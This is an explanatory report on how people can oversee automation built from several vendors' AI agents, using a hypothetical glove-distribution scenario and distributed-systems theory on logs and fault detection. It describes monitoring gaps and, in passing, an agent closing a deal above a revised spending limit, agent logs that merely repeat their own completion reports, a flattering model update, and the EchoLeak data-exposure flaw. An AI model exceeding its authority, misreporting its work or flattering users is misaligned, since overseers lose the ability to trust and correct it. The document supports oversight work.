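# Human oversight of automation built from several vendors' agents

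## Multi-vendor automation and what overseeing it requires

An AI agent is software, or a software-controlled robot, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over several steps. Most current agents combine a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with ordinary code that turns the model's output into actions such as placing an order or sending a message. The agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result and repeats. This loop lets it handle situations its designers did not foresee. It also means nobody can list in advance everything an agent with a broad task might do, so someone has to watch it while it works.

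Many organisations buy agents rather than build them. An agent's vendor is the company that supplies it or runs it for others. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent and is responsible for the result, and the overseer is the person the deployer assigns to watch the system and step in when needed. Automation becomes multi-vendor when a deployer runs agents from several vendors side by side. It extends beyond the deployer when those agents start interacting with other companies' agents.

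### Four agents and one supervisor

A hypothetical distributor of medical supplies uses an order agent from vendor A to accept customers' orders and promise delivery dates. Its purchasing agent, from vendor B, buys stock when the shelves run low. The company's main glove supplier has replaced its sales desk with an agent from vendor C. Vendor D supplies the distributor's warehouse robots, which carry pallets and pick goods, and the fleet software that assigns their jobs. One shift supervisor at the distributor watches all of it.

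At ten on Monday morning, a chain of clinics orders 600 cartons of gloves from a distributor for Thursday. The distributor's order agent finds 350 in stock, confirms the full order and passes the shortfall to the purchasing agent, which requests 250 cartons from the supplier's sales agent. The sales agent offers delivery on Wednesday. The purchasing agent accepts and books it, and the fleet software starts clearing a loading bay. This takes perhaps two minutes, and no person at the distributor or the supplier takes part.

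Now suppose the sales agent's "Wednesday" is the day the cartons leave the supplier's depot, two days' drive away, but the purchasing agent has recorded it as the day they arrive. The clinics will be 250 cartons short on Thursday. Each agent has worked as its vendor designed it to, and none of the consoles shows a problem.

### Seeing, understanding and intervening in time

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, defines oversight as keeping agents' activity visible so that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene. Because agents work at machine speed, the definition also needs a time limit. Oversight here means the ability to see what a system does, understand it, and change or stop it in time.

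To see Monday's problem, the supervisor needs the delivery promise and the stock figure behind it from the order agent, the purchase request from the purchasing agent, the fleet's bay schedule, and the sales agent's reply. The supervisor can open the reply only as the purchasing agent filed it, not as the supplier's system sent it. The supervisor also needs to know which agents are running. When IBM (2026) and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April, 70% said that teams across the business were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it.

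Supervisors also need to understand what they are watching. They could have every one of those records open and still miss the fault, because each record is accurate in its own terms but the companies use the same word to mean different things. Reid and colleagues warn that a shared message format does not remove this problem, because two companies' agents can exchange a field labelled "deadline" and attach different operational meanings to it. They suggest testing overseers' understanding by giving reviewers a finished piece of work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have stepped in. The test would measure how accurate the reviewers are and how long they take.

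A supervisor must notice a problem, work out what is wrong and act before the result can no longer be easily undone. Suppose a supplier accepts cancellations until two o'clock, and a second wholesaler could fill the gap if someone places an order by then. The supervisor notices something odd at one, spends forty minutes comparing consoles, and needs another half hour to reach a person at the supplier. By then it is ten past two, and oversight has failed even though the supervisor understood the problem and acted correctly. Once an agent has made a commitment to another company, its deployer cannot reverse it alone. The deployer must rely on the other company's goodwill, a contractual dispute process or the law, all of which move at human speed or slower.

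A reviewer also needs more ways to intervene than a stop button. Reid and colleagues would give a reviewer powers such as stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, withdrawing access to tools, undoing actions that are not yet final and switching to manual operation. In the distributor's case, pausing the purchasing agent at one o'clock would neither cancel the glove order nor withdraw the promise to the clinics, and halting the robot fleet would delay every other customer's goods. An instruction can also fail to reach the agent. In one of the report's hypothetical cases, a buyer authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises partway through a negotiation lasting several days that the limit should have been $10,000, and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

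Earlier research divided the task in a similar way. From the 1960s onwards Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed the idea of supervisory control, in which a computer controls a machine from moment to moment while a person plans, instructs the computer, monitors, intervenes and learns from the outcome. In 1995 Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, set out three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. The first level corresponds to seeing and the other two to understanding; the supervisor who realises on Monday that Thursday's delivery will fall short has reached the third. Much of this work dealt with cockpits and control rooms, where one organisation could usually say what every instrument measured, but the shift supervisor has no such organisation to ask.

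### Who governs the agents

The supervisor's authority depends on who controls each agent. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions and can change or stop any of them. It trusts the agents because it knows where they came from. A typical case is a company that coordinates specialised agents across its departments through an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks and collects the results.

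Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under common rules, either agreed among themselves or set by a mediating party such as an online marketplace. Each organisation still governs only its own agents. The shared rules cover interactions between organisations: message formats, proof of identity, and who pays when something goes wrong. The paper compares this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both sides follow rules set by the International Civil Aviation Organization.

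No one governs an open environment as a whole. Agents deal with unknown counterparties over public infrastructure, so it is sensible for them to start from distrust. Groups of participants may increase trust among themselves by voluntarily adopting standards, but no one can compel the rest to join.

The distributor's order agent, purchasing agent and robots fall under singular governance, although the framework covers only agents built on language models, so applying it to a robot fleet goes slightly beyond its stated scope. Vendors A, B and D may run the software themselves, but the governance is still singular. According to a footnote in the report, the term refers to authority over the system, and a deployer and its vendor count as jointly deploying one agent. The supplier's sales agent falls outside this arrangement. The glove purchase is federated if the two companies have a standing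 agreement that covers how their agents deal with each other. Without one, it is in the open tier, as it would be if the purchasing agent found a cheaper seller on the web and started to bargain.

Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions. They also caution that a system built to deal with human customers or suppliers will be dealing with an agent outside the deployer's control as soon as one of those people starts using one. The caution fits the distributor better, because the company made no new deployment decision. Its supplier replaced a sales desk with an agent, and the distributor's purchasing agent kept sending the same messages to the same address.

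### Why authority and information come apart

The three arrangements classify systems by authority, which is a poor guide to information. Suppose that the distributor bought its agents on ordinary terms, as services that the vendors host. The position is then roughly this:

| Agent | Deployer | Can the distributor order it to stop? | Where the detailed records of its working sit |
|---|---|---|---|
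| Order agent (vendor A) | Distributor | Yes | Vendor A's servers |
| Purchasing agent (vendor B) | Distributor | Yes | Vendor B's servers |
| Sales agent (vendor C) | Supplier | No | Vendor C's or the supplier's servers |
| Robot fleet (vendor D) | Distributor | Yes | Partly in the warehouse, partly with vendor D |

The entries in the column on stopping depend on contracts and ownership, while those in the column on records depend on where the software runs and who wrote it. A subscription gives the distributor the right to configure, restrict or cancel the order agent. It does not automatically give the distributor access to vendor A's instructions for the underlying model or the intermediate steps behind a particular promise, or notice that vendor A has changed the model. Vendors may have commercial, security or privacy reasons to withhold this information.

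One safeguard that Reid and colleagues recommend under singular governance is for deployers to audit which of their agents share an underlying model, because agents with the same model tend to share its blind spots. They cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were wrong, both gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The distributor is entitled to carry out this audit, but it cannot do so if vendors A and B do not disclose which models they use. It may then be relying on one agent to catch another's mistakes when both make the same ones.

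The paper lists opacity between organisations as a risk that becomes salient with federated governance. For agents that a company buys as a hosted service, this opacity seems to begin earlier, between deployer and vendor, in the tier where the deployer has complete authority. The paper does recognise a related difficulty in that tier: when several agents share a task, the context and reasoning behind the outcome are scattered among them, and no single record contains all of it. A deployer can at least gather the pieces if it built and hosts all its agents, but has to ask each vendor for them if it bought the agents.

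A supervisor can also have information without authority. If the supplier gave the distributor a live view of its sales agent's activity, the supervisor would see the misunderstanding over Wednesday but could not correct the sales agent. To oversee the glove order well, the supervisor needs both information about and authority over every agent whose action could still prevent the shortfall, or a quick way to reach someone who has both.

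Survey evidence suggests that executives feel the mismatch, but it does not isolate the cause. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers in IBM's survey said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. The organisations surveyed had an average of 54 incidents in the previous year in which an agent did something unintended or harmful that a person had to correct. Respondents classed 17% of these, or about nine per organisation, as severe, meaning that they took more than four hours to contain. A third of the severe incidents set off cascading system failures. IBM sells tools for governing AI, and a lack of full control could mean a lack of authority or a lack of information.

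Having a monitoring dashboard does not guarantee effective oversight. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that 66% of organisations had monitoring dashboards, but only 26% had full, real-time visibility into what their AI systems cost, which should be among the easier things to measure.

### How common mixed-vendor deployments are in 2026

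No published survey appears to count mixed-vendor deployments directly. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026) comes closest. For it, the company and the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 1,050 IT leaders in October and November 2025, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. These organisations used 12 agents on average. Of their agents, 36% were ready-made products, 34% came embedded in larger business software, and the organisations had built the remaining 30% in-house. The results do not show how many vendors supplied the 70% that came from outside, though it would be surprising if a single vendor often supplied them all. Half of the agents worked in isolation from the others. Salesforce sells both agents and the software that connects them, so it has an interest in presenting companies' agents as disconnected. Andrew Comstock, who runs its integration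 business, MuleSoft, told a press briefing covered by CIO Dive that agents from different vendors "must coexist and collaborate" within one enterprise, and that the industry was still looking for a common language for them.

Reported use of connected agents is rising fast, but the figures do not agree. KPMG (2026) found that 25% of organisations had deployed multi-agent systems in the third quarter, up from 6% in the previous two quarters. Yet CFO Dive reported from KPMG's June survey that 18% were orchestrating several agents across workflows, up from 9% earlier. The survey questions were presumably worded differently, and neither set of figures shows whose agents the respondents were connecting. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of insurers, financial firms, marketplaces and start-ups, described deliberate coordination between agents as rare in mid-2026. They had yet to see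 an organisation intentionally link different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols.

Official figures are lower still. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey answered by about 117,000 businesses and reports that roughly 18% of firms were using AI of any kind as of April. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so the share weighted by employment was higher, at 32% over the winter. KPMG's 25% for multi-agent systems alone therefore cannot describe American business as a whole. Wholesale is among the sectors that lag, and firms are least likely to use AI in functions such as distribution, production and sourcing, so the invented distributor is well ahead of its trade.

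Parts of the example are already in use. Pactum's software negotiates with suppliers on Walmart's behalf within preset limits, but when Reid and colleagues wrote in August, people were still answering for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues regard an agent on the supplier's side, the role of vendor C's product in the example, as a near-term extension of a working system.

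## Where information about the system sits and why it does not reach the overseer

Information about a system is decentralised when it sits in separate places and no party can read all of it. The distributor has authority over three of the four agents in its glove order, but much of the information its shift supervisor would want on Monday is on other companies' servers, and some of it will be gone before the clinics notice a shortfall on Thursday.

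### What an overseer may need to know

The table lists what the supervisor might look up about the order, again assuming that the distributor bought its agents as hosted services. A tool call is a request that an agent makes to other software, for example to read a stock figure or book a loading bay.

| Information | Who holds it | Who may read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration and model version | Distributor: its own settings. Vendors: built-in instructions and model version | The supervisor can read the settings, and the rest only if a vendor supplies it | Until the next change, unless someone archives old versions |
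| Permissions | Distributor's access system; supplier's system for the sales agent | Distributor's IT staff, for its own agents only | Current limits until someone changes them; old ones as long as the access log |
| Memory carried between steps or tasks | Vendors' servers | Whatever part the vendor displays | One task, or until the agent overwrites it |
| Reasoning | Developer of the underlying model | Often a summary or nothing, even for the vendor | Sometimes a single turn |
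| Messages | Sender and recipient, one copy each | Each company, its own copy | As each company decides, often weeks |
| Tool calls | The agent's vendor and the owner of the software it called | Distributor, for its own software and whatever the vendor exports | As each log's owner decides |
| Effects in the world | Distributor's stock system and warehouse; supplier's depot; carrier | Whoever owns the place or system | Stock figures until the next update; invoices for years |
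| Past tests | Vendors and model developers | Whoever they choose to show | Useful until the tested version changes |
| Past incidents | Each vendor, for its own customers; distributor, for itself | Anyone, once published | Indefinitely, once published |

For the gloves, the row on effects matters most. The purchasing agent's log contains an accepted offer marked "Wednesday", while the carrier's booking would show when the cartons actually arrive. An agent's log can also be wrong about whether it finished a job. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) examined 12 public agent systems in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* and found that only two documented a check that requires outside evidence, such as a passed test, before accepting a task as finished. With the other ten, a console that shows "complete" may only be repeating the agent's own report.

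*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) consolidates 487 public disclosures of agent failures and weaknesses, but it is not a complete count and cannot be used to calculate failure rates. The distributor can learn from such a collection that a type of failure has happened. To learn how often it happens with vendor A's agent, the distributor would need to know how many times that agent has run, and vendor A has that information.

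### What one observer sees in four architectures

How much of this information one observer can collect depends on how the agents are connected. An orchestrator usually gives the widest view. If the distributor put one in charge of its order agent, purchasing agent and robots, its log would show every task assigned and every result returned. In some of the tightly scoped systems that Reid and colleagues describe, a router passes the whole original request to a specialist agent, and often only one agent is active at a time, so the log would be close to a full account. Logs become less complete as the agents do more on their own. The orchestrator would receive the purchasing agent's booking but not the offers that agent had turned down, and the supplier's sales agent takes no tasks from the distributor's orchestrator.

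A message broker is a program that receives messages and delivers them to subscribers. An observer at the broker can see who sent what to whom and when, including exchanges that no orchestrator set up. If the senders encrypt the contents, the observer sees little more than addresses and times. The broker does not record actions that bypass it, such as an agent querying the stock database directly. It also does not record how recipients interpret messages, so a message that says "Wednesday" would look normal even if the recipient took it to mean the wrong date.

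When agents exchange messages directly, as in the glove purchase, an overseer cannot watch all the messages from one place. Four agents can form 6 pairs, and 12 agents, the average per organisation in Salesforce's survey, can form 66. Someone reading one agent's log sees only that agent's conversations. A2A (Agent2Agent), a standard for passing tasks between different vendors' agents, also hides each agent's internal workings from the other by design.

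Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages. The order agent reserves cartons, the stock figure falls, and the purchasing agent reacts. Reid and colleagues call this substrate coupling. Competing retailers' pricing systems are coupled in the same way when they adjust to one another's live prices many times a day. An archive of messages would contain nothing about this. The observer needs the history of the stock figure or the price, with a note of who changed it each time. The distributor can keep that history for its own stock, but in a market it can usually record only the price movements, not the reasons for them.

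### Why the pieces stay apart

Part of the split arises because each agent's language model acts on its own context, the text it has been given at that moment. In one of Reid and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a contractor asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot forwards the request to a booking agent but doesn't specify a departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The contractor's words are in the chatbot's context, and the assumption is in the booking agent's. An investigator would need both, so Reid and colleagues recommend logging what each agent inferred from a message as well as what it received.

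Other records are never created or do not last. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, saves conversation transcripts automatically, but Microsoft says they leave out answers based on documents in SharePoint, its file-sharing service, and that no transcripts are written for Microsoft 365 Copilot agents. If an administrator switches saving off, nobody can later recover the conversations from that period. By default, downloads cover only the last 30 days, according to Microsoft's *Work with conversation transcripts*, though customers can change the period. Microsoft also deletes Copilot Studio's telemetry, the records a running system sends out about its activity, within 29 days. Deleting an agent deletes all its chat logs, so a company that hastily removes a faulty agent may destroy the evidence of the fault.

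Sampling causes further losses. Busy systems often store only a fraction of their traces, which are the linked records of all the steps taken to carry out a request. Suppose each of the four vendors in the glove order keeps one trace in ten, chosen at random and independently of the others. The chance that all four parts of the order's trace are kept is then 0.1 to the fourth power, or one in 10,000. If the vendors all made the same choice for each order, the chance would be one in ten. Some systems also keep every trace that contains an error, but that rule would not preserve the glove order's trace, because no agent reports an error.

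Vendors also withhold information on purpose. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor might look there to see how the purchasing agent understood "Wednesday". Anthropic, which develops Claude, never shows customers the raw text. Customers receive a summary or nothing, along with an encrypted copy that they send back unchanged in longer exchanges. If vendor B's agent runs on Claude, vendor B could have the full reasoning on its own servers and be unable to read it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, released in 2025, also showed only summaries of their reasoning and discarded the reasoning after each turn. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for the summaries, and OpenAI also cited competitive advantage when it introduced its first reasoning model in 2024. Similar concerns affect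 product documentation. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of AI vendors' self-reports to public-sector buyers, cites interview research in which worries about competitors, legal exposure and reputation influenced what companies disclosed.

Privacy and confidentiality also limit what an overseer can see. A clinic's orders may reveal what it treats, and a confidentiality agreement may cover a supplier's prices. Microsoft cites the handling of sensitive data as one reason for restricting transcripts. The University of Manchester's *Copilot chats and Teams meeting recaps to expire after 30 days* announced that older Copilot conversations would be deleted automatically as part of the university's data-handling policy. Data can also be protected before it reaches a log. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents work with placeholders instead of customers' details, while separate software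 fills in the real values that a recipient is authorised to see. This protects the clinics, but a supervisor reading the agent's log could not tell which clinic an order belonged to without access to that software.

Sometimes the vendor does not have the information either, because it relies on a subcontractor. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Breeze, an agent builder from the business-software company HubSpot. A customer configures the agent by filling in a template, HubSpot runs it, and OpenAI supplies the model. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect how the model behaves. A cloud company can add another layer, as Amazon does when it offers Claude through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, customers who moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the Claude 4 models began to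 receive a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning.

That change was documented, as was a later one. Anthropic's *使用擴展思考進行構建*, the Chinese edition of its guide to building with extended thinking, lists a reasoning summary as the default for Claude Opus 4.6 and an empty field as the default for Opus 4.7. A vendor that upgraded without noticing this would have kept a working agent but lost part of its log. Other changes come without notice. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42, a developer on OpenAI's forum, reported that one type of summary had stopped appearing, though a single user's report does not establish what OpenAI changed. A clearer case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later acknowledged that it had not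 announced it in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Business customers can often tie an agent to a fixed version of a model, but in the glove order the vendors make that choice.

### What vendors disclose

The AI Agent Index shows how much a buyer could learn before signing a contract. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 prominent general-purpose agents, 13 of them enterprise platforms, and searched public sources up to 31 December 2025 for 45 fields of information about each. They did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, including 135 of the 240 on safety, evaluation and social impact.

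The results that bear most directly on oversight are these:

| What the public information showed | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
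| A system card (a report on tests and risks) for the agent itself | 4 |

A paying customer may learn more than this under contract, and a vendor may keep records that it does not advertise. The index also leaves out specialised products, so it provides no direct evidence on warehouse robots or agents that only handle purchasing. Among the agents it covers, enterprise products are the closest to what the distributor would buy, and they had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty compared with 44% for chat products.

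The companies that develop the underlying models are not especially open either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The 2025 edition used revised indicators and added new companies, so part of the fall may come from the change in method. However, some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it no longer did. Use and impact after release were among the topics on which companies disclosed least, and a deployer would need this information to learn from other customers' experience.

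IBM scored 95, the highest result in that index's history, yet Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop agents on IBM's watsonx platform. A company can be open about its model and still leave customers unsure how to control an agent built with it.

Neither index examined the records that agents produce as they run. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) examined one sample trace from each of six systems, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. It checked whether an investigator could recover seven things: the agent's inputs, the policy behind its decision, who operated it, what it had authority to do, its reasoning, the action it took and the resulting state. The action was fully recoverable in all six traces and the reasoning in none. Three traces lacked the policy. Overall completeness ranged from 43% to 86%.

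The samples were handmade illustrations, and Solozobov alone classified them, using self-designed software, so the scores do not justify ranking vendors. The contrast between action and reasoning is easier to believe, because an action must reach something outside the agent to have any effect, and other software can record it there.

### The case for keeping information apart

Engineers have long had good reasons to divide information. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways of splitting a small indexing program into modules. In the first, the modules followed the order of processing and shared a format for stored text, so changing the format meant changing every module. In the second, each module hid a design decision behind a fixed set of functions, and the same change affected only one module. This principle, known as information hiding, is part of why vendor B can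 replace its model without the distributor having to rewrite its stock system.

Information hiding still makes sense between agents, because the purchasing agent should not depend on how the sales agent works inside. That reason does not apply to the overseer, since a person can read a record without making any program depend on it. Information hiding also works best when a module reliably does what its interface specifies, and nobody can completely specify the behavior of an agent built on a language model. When such an agent behaves unexpectedly, the overseer may be able to find the cause only in the part that is hidden.

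Privacy limits what an overseer should see, but it seldom rules out oversight. To catch the glove shortfall, the supervisor needs quantities, dates and the meaning of "Wednesday", but not patients' names. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks jointly improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Deletion is harder to reconcile with oversight. A thirty-day retention period is ample for an order that fails on Thursday but too short for a fault that builds up over a quarter. Retention periods should therefore depend partly on how long faults take to surface.

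Vendors withhold more than the protection of trade secrets justifies. A vendor can keep its model's internals and its own instructions private and still disclose which model an agent uses, when that model changed and how the agent performed in tests. It is harder to decide whether vendors should disclose an agent's raw reasoning. The reasoning might show how the agent misread a word, but Ng and colleagues argue that an agent's account of itself does not accurately reflect its behaviour. If they are right, the overseer loses less by not seeing the reasoning than by not seeing the tool calls. Secrecy is easier to justify between companies that are bargaining, since a supplier that revealed its lowest acceptable price would soon be paid no more than that. Reid and colleagues propose shared monitoring of the agents' combined behaviour, without asking for counterparties to be fully inspectable.

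Security is a good argument against putting everything in one place. Ng and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose data without the user clicking on anything. It received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. An attacker who subverts an agent can try to extract whatever that agent can read, so a store of every vendor's records would be an attractive target. An attacker could do more harm with a console that also commanded all four agents. But vendors can keep their own records and answer a supervisor's question about a single order, logging who asked. For the gloves, the answer would have to arrive before the supplier stops accepting cancellations at two o'clock.

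## What can and cannot be worked out from separate records

Even if all four vendors promptly give the supervisor everything they recorded, each log leaves out the events that the vendor's software did not record. Control theorists call this removal of events from the full history "projection". For example, if the full history is "approve, reserve, pay, reserve", a vendor that logs only reservations has "reserve, reserve". That log keeps the two reservations in the right order but doesn't show whether either came before or after the payment.

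### Order without a common clock

Sorting all the entries by timestamp looks like the obvious way to merge the logs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), explained why it can fail and defined a kind of order that needs no clocks. He treats a system as a set of processes that exchange messages, each with its own sequence of events. One event happened before another in these cases only:

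1. Both belong to the same process, and the first comes earlier in its sequence.
2. The first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt.
3. A chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other. Concurrent events may be minutes apart, but no chain of messages connects them, so neither can have affected the other through the system. In the glove order, the purchase request happened before the sales agent's reply, which happened before the booking. A robot moving an unrelated pallet at about that time is concurrent with all three. The "happened before" relation is therefore a partial order, which ranks some pairs of events but not others.

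Software can track this order with counters. Each process raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message, and the recipient moves its own counter past the value it receives. An event that happened before another always has the lower number. However, a lower number does not prove that an event happened before another, because concurrent events also get numbers, and which number is lower depends on how busy each process has been.

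Real clocks drift. Lamport puts the error of a typical crystal-controlled clock at about one part in a million, or 0.09 seconds a day, so two clocks drifting in opposite directions would be two seconds apart after about twelve days. Servers usually correct their clocks over the network long before that, but a warehouse robot that has been offline may not have. A timestamp does not show how accurate the clock was.

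Some messages also travel outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person makes a request on one computer and then phones a friend, who makes a second request on another computer. The system may rank the second request first because it has no record of the call. The same problem arises when a supervisor approves something by phone.

### An approval and a payment

The distributor requires approval before payment. Vendor A's agent approves invoices and logs only approvals, while vendor B's agent pays them and logs only payments. Whichever happens first, vendor A's log contains one approval and vendor B's contains one payment, so neither log shows whether the order was reversed. Stavros Tripakis uses the same case in *Decentralized Observation Problems* (2005), with two letters in place of the approval and the payment, to show that observers can lack the information to answer a simple question.

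Now pool the logs, with clocks that may differ by up to two seconds. The approval carries the time 10:00:00.0 and the payment 10:00:00.5. Both of these histories fit:

| | Rule kept | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor B's clock compared with vendor A's | The same | One second ahead |
| Approval, by vendor A's clock | 10:00:00.0 | 10:00:00.0 |
| Payment, by vendor A's clock | 10:00:00.5 | 9:59:59.5 |
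| Entry in vendor A's log | Approval, 10:00:00.0 | Approval, 10:00:00.0 |
| Entry in vendor B's log | Payment, 10:00:00.5 | Payment, 10:00:00.5 |

The events lie half a second apart in both histories, and the pooled records are identical, so no analysis can tell which history occurred. With this margin of error, the timestamps show the order only if they differ by more than two seconds.

A message identifier can show the order of events in two vendors' records without any clock. When vendor A's agent approves an invoice, it generates a new random code, logs it and sends it to vendor B's agent, which records the code and then pays. The approval must have come before the payment, because the code was sent after the approval and received before vendor B's agent paid. This works only if the code is generated with the approval and recorded before the payment. An invoice number would not work,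 because both agents have it before the approval. A code that vendor B's agent added to its record after paying would not work either.

If vendor B's log is complete, a payment without a code proves that the agent paid without having received an approval, which is what the distributor wants to prevent. Vendor B's log alone is enough to detect this. The missing code does not prove that the payment came before the approval, since an approval may have existed and not yet arrived. Carrying such identifiers through every vendor's software is a separate engineering task.

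### A snapshot of a running system

An overseer may want to know the current state of the whole system rather than the order of past events. Reading the consoles one at a time can give a picture that was never true at any moment. Suppose a supplier's depot hands a pallet of 250 cartons to a carrier. An overseer who checks the depot's stock before the handover and the carrier's load after it will count 500 cartons, while one who checks the carrier before and the depot after will count none.

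Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), describe the same problem with a token that two processes pass back and forth, and give a method that avoids it. The method records the state of every process and the messages in transit on every channel:

1. Any process can start. It records its own state, then sends a special message, the marker, down each outgoing channel before it sends anything else.
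2. A process that receives its first marker records its own state at once, notes the channel that the marker came through as empty, and sends markers down its own outgoing channels.
3. When a marker arrives on another channel, the process notes as "in transit" the messages that reached it on that channel after it recorded its state and before the marker.

Someone then assembles the pieces into a snapshot, which may show a state the system was never in. Chandy and Lamport prove, however, that the system could have reached that state from the one in which recording began, and could have gone from it to the one in which recording ended. That is enough to detect any condition that persists once it is true, such as a deadlock in which two agents each wait for the other to reply. A deadlock that appears in the snapshot still exists when recording ends. If the snapshot shows none, there was none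 when recording began, but one may have formed since.

A complete snapshot requires every participant to record its state when the first marker arrives, forward markers and hand over what it recorded, and the channels must deliver messages in order and without loss. The distributor could write these duties into its contracts with vendors A, B and D, but it has no contract with vendor C. If the supplier's sales agent ignores markers, the purchasing agent waits for one that never comes and cannot finish recording that channel. The snapshot then covers only the distributor's side of the glove order.

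### Faults that one observer can detect

Control theorists have also studied how much observers can detect with little or no communication. *Coordinated Decentralized Protocols for Failure Diagnosis of Discrete Event Systems* (Debouk, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 2000) describes three arrangements of local diagnosers, programs that infer faults from what they observe. Under certain assumptions, these could diagnose every type of failure that one central diagnoser could. Yin and Lafortune (2015) point out that the local diagnosers in the third arrangement work independently. *Decentralized failure diagnosis of discrete event systems* (Qiu and Kumar, 2006) covers diagnosers that communicate neither with each other nor with a coordinator. These diagnosers need the system to have a property that Qiu and Kumar call codiagnosability, which means that at least one diagnoser always detects a fault within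 a bounded delay.

For the exact definition, let *L* be the set of all event sequences that the system can produce and *K* the fault-free ones among them. A sequence that has become faulty stays faulty. Write *M*ᵢ(*s*) for what observer *i* records of a sequence *s*. The system is codiagnosable if there is a number *n* such that:

> for every faulty sequence *s* and every continuation *t* of at least *n* events that the system can produce, there is an observer *i* for which every sequence *u* in *L* with *M*ᵢ(*u*) = *M*ᵢ(*st*) is also faulty.

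In other words, some observer can rule out every fault-free explanation of its own log. Different observers may catch different faults, but the same *n* must hold for every fault. The delay is measured in events, so it could last milliseconds or a week.

Qiu and Kumar (2005), in *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures*, give a small automaton, a model with a fixed set of states and the events that lead from one to another. Here it is with payments and delivery scans in place of their letters:

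| State | Event | Next state | Who records the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | Payment | 1 | Observer 1 |
| 1 | Delivery scan | 1 | Observer 2 |
| 0 (start) | Hidden fault | 2 | Nobody |
| 2 | Payment | 3 | Observer 1 |
| 3 | Payment | 4 | Observer 1 |
| 4 | Delivery scan | 4 | Observer 2 |

Normally the system pays once and then scans any number of deliveries. After the fault it pays twice. Observer 2 records scans in both cases, so it can never detect the fault. Observer 1 detects it when it records the second payment, two events after the fault, so the system is codiagnosable with *n* = 2.

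Detection can still come too late, so Qiu and Kumar add a stricter test that requires an observer to detect the fault before the system's behaviour becomes unsafe. The system fails this test if the second payment is itself the damage, because observer 1's log still looks normal one event earlier. It passes if the damage comes only with the next event after that payment.

The approval and payment are not codiagnosable from the original two logs, because each log looks the same in both histories. They become codiagnosable when vendor A's code is added, because vendor B's log then immediately shows any payment made without the code.

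### Pooled records and the limits of checking in advance

Pooling separate records can expose faults that no observer could detect alone. *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (Tripakis and Rudie, 2021) gives an example that can be restated in terms of approvals and payments. A normal run alternates between the two, and a faulty run ends with extra payments. Vendor A's log gives only the number of approvals, and vendor B's gives only the number of payments. Once the run is over, anyone with both totals can check for extra payments by comparing them, without needing a clock.

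A requirement is jointly observable if no two possible histories, one that meets it and one that breaks it, look the same to every observer. A deployer would like to check this before agreeing with vendors which events to log. However, Tripakis proved in 2001, and published in a journal in 2004, that no algorithm can give the right answer for every system, requirement and division of events between two observers.

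The proof assumes that finite automata describe both the system and the requirement, and that runs can be of any length. Each observer records its own fixed set of events, completely and in order, but without timestamps to show how they interleave with the other observer's. A central point receives both records after the run and decides whether the run met the requirement. The result rules out a checking procedure that works for every case, but particular cases can be easy, as the approval and payment were. In *Decentralized diagnosability of regular languages is undecidable*, Sengupta and Tripakis (2002) reached a similar result for detecting faults within a bounded number of steps.

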